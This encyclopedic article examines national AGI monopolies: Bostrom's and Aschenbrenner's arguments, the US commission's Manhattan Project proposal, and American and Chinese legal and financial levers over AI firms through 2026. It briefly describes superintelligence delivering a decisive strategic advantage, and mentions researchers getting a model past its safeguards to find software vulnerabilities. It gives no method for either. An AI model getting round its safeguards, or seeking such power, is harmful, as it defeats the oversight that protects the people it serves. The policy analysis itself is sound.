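# National monopolies on artificial general intelligence: state-run projects that shut out rivals

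## What is a national AGI monopoly?

A national monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists when one government's project has AGI and can stop everyone else from getting it. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. No government holds such a monopoly as of December 2026. The idea comes from forecasts, policy proposals and comparisons with the atomic bomb. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, either of which might try to build AGI under state control and keep it from everyone else.

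Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the argument about AGI monopolies is about superintelligence, because the writers who take monopoly seriously expect AGI to do AI research and so to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so when Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, the Common Dreams article *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he meant the older, technical sense.

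Two more terms, compute and model weights, explain how anyone could monopolise software. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The most advanced models need many thousands of specialised chips, which are bulky and come from a few suppliers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files that a spy could steal, and anyone who copies them has the model. A would-be monopolist therefore has to deny rivals the chips and guard the weights.

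### Ownership and exclusion

The debate often merges two questions: who owns or directs the project, and whether anyone else may build. They come apart easily.

The US government started, owned and oversaw the country's nuclear weapons project. It also excluded others by controlling the technology at home and trying to slow its spread abroad. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, in Mint, contrasts this history with the way AI has developed.

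The Genesis Mission is a state-directed AI project that does not shut out rivals. President Trump set up this federal programme to apply AI to science through an executive order in November 2025, which compared the task's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The programme relies on private developers, who continue to build their own models. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) puts their compute commitments to it at $2.4 billion. Government shareholdings need not shut out rivals either, since a government can own shares in a company without banning its competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses them as a question of how to distribute the wealth from AI.

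A state could also enforce a monopoly held by a private company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketches a hypothetical "AGI Corp" whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Friendly governments would subsidize it, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. The final combination, private ownership with no exclusion, roughly describes the United States now. Several companies compete there, and as of 2025 Bostrom knew of no national government that was publicly running a frontier AGI effort.

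A national AGI monopoly requires both state ownership or direction of an AGI project and the exclusion of rivals. The state can direct a project without owning it. Officials could decide what to build and who might use it while engineers stayed on a company payroll and shareholders kept their shares. The excluded rivals can be domestic or foreign. The United States already excludes foreigners by restricting exports of advanced AI chips, but it does so without a state AGI project.

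### Where the idea came from

Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considered whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to create such an order, and he called the lead it would need a decisive strategic advantage. A member of KatjaGrace's online reading group quoted this as an advantage "sufficient for complete world domination" (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

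Bostrom's historical example was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and did not use them to take over. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of that chapter, gives his reasons for the restraint. States are wary of risking everything, coalitions split, and a first strike on Soviet cities would have killed an enormous number of people. Bostrom argued that these restraints might fail with superintelligence. An AI system might not share a government's caution or internal quarrels, and a state that could disarm every other country without killing anybody would face a much easier choice than President Truman did.

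The same book describes both elements of a national monopoly, in a passage quoted at length in Mark Carrigan's *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023). Bostrom wrote that once respected scientists thought superintelligence was close, intelligence agencies would start watching the groups working on it. A project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and governments might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. He thought it would be fairly easy to track a few well-funded leaders but much harder to prevent all work everywhere, since AI research then needed only a personal computer. Frontier projects now need many chips, which makes them easier to find. Carrigan calls the passage politically naive because it treats technology firms as separate from the national security apparatus, when they were already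 closely tied to it.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence would follow by 2030. He did not think the government would have to literally nationalise the labs. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud providers, labs and the government. He insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, whether anyone liked it or not. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), noted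 that he was an AI investor, though this does not bear on whether his reasoning is sound.

Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of economic relations with China, asked for such a programme. The request came first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members voted for. The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most other writers mean by superintelligence. It also recommended that the executive branch get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies,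 and that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence procurement system, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

The commissioners' stated reason was that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will shift the balance of power and gain economically far into the century. They judged the two countries roughly even across emerging technologies, but found the United States ahead in AI models, total compute and advanced chips, with China advancing fast. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time and should not count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government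 had it than the Chinese government. That leaves open whether the winner could control it, and he conceded only that there were risks along the way.

Read literally, the recommendation calls for state direction but says little about excluding domestic rivals. It does not ask Congress to forbid American companies to build AGI on their own, and Kuiken described contracts with them, modelled on the Apollo programme. The exclusion it implies is of foreign rivals, and a separate recommendation in the same report calls for a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, went further in one of its *Memos to the President*. It called for several Manhattan-style programmes running in parallel, one of them a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general officer. It also wanted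 the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had weaponised against the United States. The commission's recommendation also quickly met opposition, including from the physicist Max Tegmark, who replied, "An AGI race is a suicide race".

### Two projects at once

Bostrom describes the vision behind these proposals, with some irony, as an American project competing with a Chinese one for "perpetual cosmic hegemony". Each project would have a monopoly at home and compete for a world monopoly, which only one could hold. If neither won, the result would be a duopoly that shut out everybody else.

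The scenario starts when one government centralises AI development by merging the leading labs, or by picking one developer as national champion and giving it the chips. The other state concludes that its rival is building a decisive weapon and centralises its own labs in response. Both then move researchers into secure facilities, stop the publication of methods and the release of weights, and tighten export controls. In the last stage, each side turns to third countries. Aschenbrenner wants the American side to enforce a nonproliferation regime and to offer other countries a deal modelled on civilian nuclear cooperation, in which they would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects and accepting limits on military uses.

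All of this is conjecture apart from the chip controls, and any step in the sequence might not happen. China's leading developers currently do the opposite, releasing the weights of strong models for anyone to download. *Two Loops* (2026), by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, treats that openness as a source of Chinese industrial strength. A rival might also sabotage the first state's project instead of copying it, an idea that its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

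*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), describes a "US National Project" in which Washington takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development while working to stop other countries from advancing. Barnett and Scher are not neutral, as they belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. The project would aim at intelligence recursion, this report's term for AI systems doing AI research on their own, with each generation building the next. The paper lists seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order the dangers would arise.

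| What the project must do | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Stay ahead of other countries | China overtakes the United States |
| Keep dangerous capabilities from spreading | Terrorists use AI to make biological weapons |
| Avoid war | Russia threatens nuclear war to prevent an intelligence recursion |
| Get past technical limits | Progress needs more compute than the country owns |
| Keep the AI under control | Developers could have made it safe but rushed |
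| Turn the AI lead into a decisive advantage | Superintelligence cannot prevent a nuclear second strike |
| Govern itself | Officials use AI to seize power |

Any one of these failures would defeat the project's purpose, and several would be catastrophes for everyone else too. The requirements also conflict. Moving fast helps the project stay ahead, but keeping the AI under control may require a pause of unknown length. Secrecy protects the weights but hides the project from the legislators and courts that would need to notice an abuse of power. Turning a lead into a decisive advantage is the step most likely to frighten a nuclear-armed rival into war. A project that sought only a secure lead and left other states' deterrents alone would avoid some of these risks, but it would not achieve a monopoly.

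### The case for a state project

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for a monopoly. Whoever steals a model's weights has the model, so he argues that a lab penetrated by a foreign intelligence service is building superintelligence for that service. He doubts that any private company can hold out against the full effort of a major state, because the defence would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, some of which only a government can provide. He thinks this argument is sufficient by itself. It shows that labs need government help, but not that the government must own them. In Barnett and Scher's alternative "Light-Touch" world, companies work much as defence contractors do, mostly independent but subject to state security requirements. The case for a monopoly also depends on the claim that a leak from any lab is intolerable, so that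 no lab with weaker security may be allowed near the frontier.

A second argument concerns racing among companies. A firm that wants to take three months to check a worrying model knows that its competitors may not wait. A merged project could use part of its lead for safety work, provided it was also ahead of foreign rivals. Barnett and Scher think the strategy is too dangerous, but grant that centralisation might give some breathing room and that a later halt would be simpler with fewer developers. Events in 2026 support the worry about competition, though not necessarily the case for a merger. More than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter urging the industry to pace itself, the heads of several companies backed a slowdown, and the White House then got developers to accept outside evaluators inside their labs, according to the Townhall column. The developers agreed voluntarily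 and without merging, but nobody has yet seen whether the arrangement holds when one company is about to pull ahead.

Another argument for a national project is that it would put AGI under public control. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in command of superintelligence to one in command of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks it plausible that such a person could overthrow the government. He argues that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have centuries of practice behind them, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Bostrom replies that an American project would leave about 96 percent of the world's population without ownership or influence. Even Americans might have less say than "public control" implies, since only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed. Aschenbrenner is aware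 of that precedent and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials.

The last argument, about being first, makes the others urgent. If a lead of months could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner believes, then a democracy that leaves its best scientists and chips scattered among competing firms risks a defeat it cannot reverse. Pooling them might widen the lead, but it might also slow the work, and his own account of the atomic programme's early days gives some reason to worry. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of support, and an American committee then ignored for months a British report that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy again, and concludes that it should start sooner. The same history could equally be a reason to leave the work with the companies that are already ahead. Which conclusion is right depends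 on how long a lead would last and how much it would matter.

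## How could the United States take over AGI development and shut out private rivals?

No American statute gives the president a general power to take over AI companies. Officials who wanted a state project would have to stretch older powers written for arms factories, exports and wartime shortages, or ask Congress for new ones. The Trump administration tried several of the old powers in 2026, mostly on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It gained considerable influence over what a company sells and to whom, but almost none over who may develop AI.

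### Voluntary agreements

A voluntary agreement needs no statute, because the companies can withdraw from it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. He had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May. According to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to argue that that order's 90-day review window would slow American labs in their competition with China.

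The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies signed the one-page document, which is described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised internal controls on models in training and in use, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The text leaves open whether Congress should "over time" turn the promises into law. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", conceding that it is not legally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies accepted deadlines of the end of the year for the teams and auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the controls.

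Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) described it as a guard against too much regulation, and its first official meeting, on 15 October, fits that description. Members adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The force's most concrete task is a system through which labs would warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Officials planning a takeover would want that information, but the system gives them no power to carry one out.

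Antitrust law is an obstacle to the voluntary merger of the companies' work that Aschenbrenner expects. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that even this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The government could help by sponsoring a voluntary agreement, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies that cooperate under one a defence against antitrust claims. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, is also one of the Force's four leaders. An administration that wanted a merger could therefore remove much of the antitrust obstacle, though competitors and customers could still sue.

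### Procurement

A government that buys AI can attach conditions to the purchase, or refuse to buy. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used the model.

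Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. According to Lawfare, two statutes let the government exclude a risky supplier. One is a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which can reach all federal contracts.

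Courts split over the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a court in California held that the designation violated the defence statute and that the whole campaign against the company was unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military tasks, whatever its motives. That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in the department's work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

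The ban on all business with defence contractors was the dangerous part of Hegseth's order, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold defence contracts and distribute Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Read literally, the order could have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing power, which would have nearly shut it out of frontier development. The California court called the ban a "secondary boycott" and held that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Without such a ban, the government can stop buying from a developer but cannot use procurement to stop it from building. While the cases were in court, Anthropic released two new models, and its latest funding round valued it at $965 billion.

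Procurement also works best when there are several sellers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", which would not be true under a monopoly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster and forbids vendors to disable deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The memorandum secures the government's access to models that private companies continue to build.

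The Genesis Mission has the same limit. Executive Order 14363, which set it up, invokes the Manhattan Project, but it directs the Energy Department to connect federal data and the national laboratories' supercomputers so that scientists can train and use AI for research in fields such as energy and materials. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot forbid a private company to train a model, and this one contains no such ban. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which compete with one another for customers and researchers. The mission has no mandate to build AGI and no power to exclude anyone, though it might someday give a state AGI project its computers and administrators.

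### Public shareholdings

If a company agreed to sell, shares would give the government votes and inside information without a seizure. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). On 5 June Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Asked in an interview about OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 1 October 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

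Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory version, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. Buntz names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets. Congress has broad power to tax, but the firms would surely argue that a tax on so few companies, paid in shares, is in effect a taking of property.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would not let anyone direct the company, but a half stake in each of three rival firms could give the government much more power. If the shares carried ordinary votes and one official cast them all, the government could push the three to merge or make one of them stop. Sanders presents the bill as a way to share wealth, which does not require using the votes this way. Google and Meta would remain outside, so the government still would not have a monopoly.

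To keep government ownership from drifting towards control, Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold the shares, with capped or suspended votes and no power to direct what models produce. He also worries that a government with money in a company may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. This leniency could put newcomers at a disadvantage, which would be a weak form of exclusion even if nobody planned it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that foreigners will not trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government.

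### Export controls on chips and models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main basis for American controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has used its export powers to keep advanced AI chips from China. It can also act privately by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells that company it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, before it sent one about an AI model in June 2026.

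Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

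The letter's legal grounds were shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on the 2018 Act's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also held in published opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators think Commerce lacks that power now. The military-intelligence rule was also an odd basis for excluding all foreigners, since it concerns only particular countries. One Anthropic customer, a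 firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

Negotiation ended the controls while that suit was pending. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also claimed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check.

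Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, dedicated staff to work with government evaluators, and a share of the company's compute for testing and research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

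A rule about foreigners had thus cut off Americans as well, and the threat of another letter gave officials a say over releases that no statute grants them. The threat also affected OpenAI, which had received no letter. At the government's request, it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of administration-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

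An administration that wanted a monopoly could send such letters to every lab except its favourite. Those labs would have to keep their best models from foreign customers and researchers, and might have to withdraw them altogether, as Anthropic did. But they could keep training new models with American staff. A court reviewing the letters would also closely examine why one company did not receive one, especially after the finding of retaliation in the Pentagon case.

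### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the president the strongest existing presidential power over private industry. Under the Act, the president can require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

Hegseth threatened to use the Act on 24 February 2026, at a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the company did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth chose the label and dropped the threat to use the Act. The California court later counted that threat against him, because a company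 cannot easily be both indispensable to national security and a danger to it.

Nobody has tested whether the Act could force a developer to hand over a model on the government's terms. Anthropic could have objected, because the regulations under the Act generally let a supplier refuse a priority order when the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and its two restrictions were such terms. But the Commerce Department can override such refusals, and judges tend to defer to the executive on defence needs.

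For a monopolist, the power over supplies matters more than the power over any one model. The "DX" rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI suppliers rests on the Defense Production Act. If a state project's orders for chips, memory and power equipment all went to the front of the queue, private labs would get what was left. During a shortage that might be very little, even if officials never forbade anyone to build anything. But before using the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. With AI chips in short supply, a determined president could probably make that finding.

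### Secrecy and licences

The government can classify its own research more easily than a private company's. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced for it. This can include a lab's work under a government contract, but normally not work the lab does with its own money and staff. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only once someone applies for a patent, and a lab can avoid applying by keeping its training methods as trade secrets.

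Information about nuclear weapon design is the exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whether or not they work for the government. Congress would have to pass a similar law to make private AGI research secret by default. That law would face First Amendment challenges from the start, and because much of the basic science is already published, it would mainly protect new advances.

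Requiring a licence for large training runs would be the most direct way to shut out domestic rivals. Congress could forbid anyone to train a model using more than a set amount of compute without a permit, and the executive could then grant permits to only one project. Large runs need many chips in few places, so inspectors could find most violators, though Congress would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. No federal law requires such a permit now. The nearest precedent was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations but did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

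Bills now in circulation are much less restrictive than a requirement for a permit to train. The FRONTIER Act before Congress would require internal risk management, corporate oversight and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that a draft Anthropic has promoted would let regulators block the release of a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Laws like these are meant to apply to every developer. They could still favour large companies, which can better afford auditors, but they would leave several competitors in the market.

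### Seizure with compensation

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. But the president can't do this alone. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 had included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A president who took over an AI lab today without a new statute would also lack authority from Congress, and would have a weaker case than Truman did.

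Congress could authorize a takeover, but it would also have to fund it. At its June 2026 valuation, Anthropic alone would cost about as much as a year of US military spending. Buying it still might not give the government everything it needed, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which also develop their own models. The government would get Anthropic's weights, code and contracts, but Amazon and Google would still own many of the machines.

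### The dispute over nationalisation

Several people who run AI companies have raised the subject themselves. During the Pentagon dispute, Altman said "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. Futurism, which reported the remark, also quoted the journalist Casey Newton's view that Altman does not want nationalisation now. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that firms that threaten white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military will bring nationalisation on themselves.

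The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left that the government should use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and he treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. His evidence includes an Anthropic researcher's public estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 percent, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left the company because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

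He is wrong about the law on both points, because the Act no longer contains a power to requisition and the Constitution requires compensation. His argument also has a political problem. He objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but a seizure under a defence statute would give the technology to that same security state. He could reply that voters can at least replace the people who run a government, but the strength of that reply depends on whether they still could once the government controlled AGI.

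In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that competition is how a society discovers which ideas work, and that government ownership would put officials in charge of choosing the firms, technical approaches and uses. He thinks broad taxes and general regulation could deal with the public's concerns at less cost.

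This is a good answer to Sanders, because a tax can share out wealth without anyone in government holding shares. It is a weaker answer to people who want a state project for security, since taxes do not protect model weights from foreign spies. To answer them, Thierer's side would do better to point to the defence-contractor model, under which the government could impose strict security on several companies without merging them. His argument about discovery also counts against a monopoly meant to reach AGI first, because if nobody yet knows which methods lead to AGI, a project that closes down every approach but its own may fall behind.

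### Would a seized company keep its staff and its pace?

No government has seized a frontier AI company, so the evidence is indirect. Officials can take shares, computers and files, but they cannot make researchers stay. California, where most of the leading labs are, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who disliked working for the government could immediately move to another lab, unless the government had closed the other labs too. A full monopoly would therefore keep its staff better than seizing one company would, because researchers could not do the work anywhere else in the country.

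Lab employees often hold shares in their companies. If the government paid the market price for those shares, many employees would become rich enough to leave, and if it paid nothing, as Ackerman proposes, they would lose much of their reason to stay. Some also joined for reasons that might conflict with military work. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its usage limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Foreign researchers would face the largest obstacle. Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's newest models for two weeks, and a classified project might shut them out permanently. Security checks are also slow. The clearance that let Anthropic support classified work took 18 months.

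A state project could pool chips that rival companies now hold separately and put its own orders first. If AI systems come to do most of the research, losing people will matter less than losing compute. Until then, a sudden seizure would probably delay the project by months, about the size of the lead its advocates fear losing. Contracts that left the companies intact would disrupt the work far less, which may be why even Aschenbrenner expects something closer to contracts than to a seizure.

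### Steps taken by December 2026

Kalash argues that nationalisation begins with shareholdings, procurement and export controls, and that by this definition it has already begun. The government has gained influence over the companies, but several American developers still compete at the frontier, and officials have not stopped any of them from training a model.

| Step towards exclusion | Position in December 2026 |
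|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | In force since 2022 |
| Keep foreigners from using a particular model | Done for 18 days in June 2026, then lifted |
| Approve a model's first customers | Done for Mythos 5 and, at the government's request, for GPT-5.6 |
| Bar a developer from Defense Department work | Done to Anthropic; an appeals court upheld it |
| Bar defence contractors from all business with a developer | Ordered against Anthropic; a court ruled it unlawful |
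| Take shares in a frontier developer | Discussed |
| Compel a developer under the Defense Production Act | Threatened, then dropped |
| Classify private AI research | Not done; would need a new law |
| Require a licence to train large models | Not done; would need a new law |
| Seize a developer | Not done; would need a new law and compensation |

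## How much control does the Chinese state have over AGI development?

The Chinese government has more ways to steer AI companies than the American government has, and it uses them more routinely. It buys shares in the companies, subsidises the chips it wants them to use and limits where their best researchers may travel. But several Chinese companies still compete to build the strongest model, and as of December 2026 there is no public evidence of officials merging them or telling any to stop.

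### AGI in official plans

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out in March 2026 and guides Chinese policy until 2030, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, although the Politburo had briefly mentioned the term at a study session in 2023, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. This is the plan's only line about AGI, and it takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* takes this to mean that the drafters probably don't understand how important AGI would be, but they may instead doubt that it is close.

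Even the wording is disputed, because the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan reads it that way in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' views on the plan. But Chinese researchers also use the phrase for AGI in the American sense, so we can't tell from the phrase alone what officials meant. Costigan has better evidence in the government's 2026 work report, which leaves AGI out of its priorities, though these cover only one year. She concludes that officials see AGI as worthwhile long-term research but do not want to stake the country's future on it.

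Officials are far more specific about spreading AI through the economy, under a programme called "AI+", than about AGI. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The half-sentence on AGI includes no date, budget or responsible agency.

The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a policy of using the "national system" to mobilise resources for AI while giving priority to practical applications. Chinese officials use that phrase for the state-led effort that produced the country's atomic bomb and first satellite. It could therefore suggest a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI, but the policy's emphasis on applications also supports other views of China's intentions.

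### Money and votes

China's state AI fund has bought only a small stake in DeepSeek, a private lab in Hangzhou. China set up the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with $8.8 billion, and in May 2026 Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) described it as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which the fund put in only about 980 million yuan, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). At a valuation above $50 billion, that is a stake of no more than about 0.3 percent.

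The state fund did get unusual terms. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that only the state fund invested directly, kept its votes and could sell when it liked. Tencent invested about ten times as much and did not get these terms. The fund's 0.3 percent stake is too small to outvote other shareholders, but the exception suggests that Liang did not think he could treat the state as an ordinary investor.

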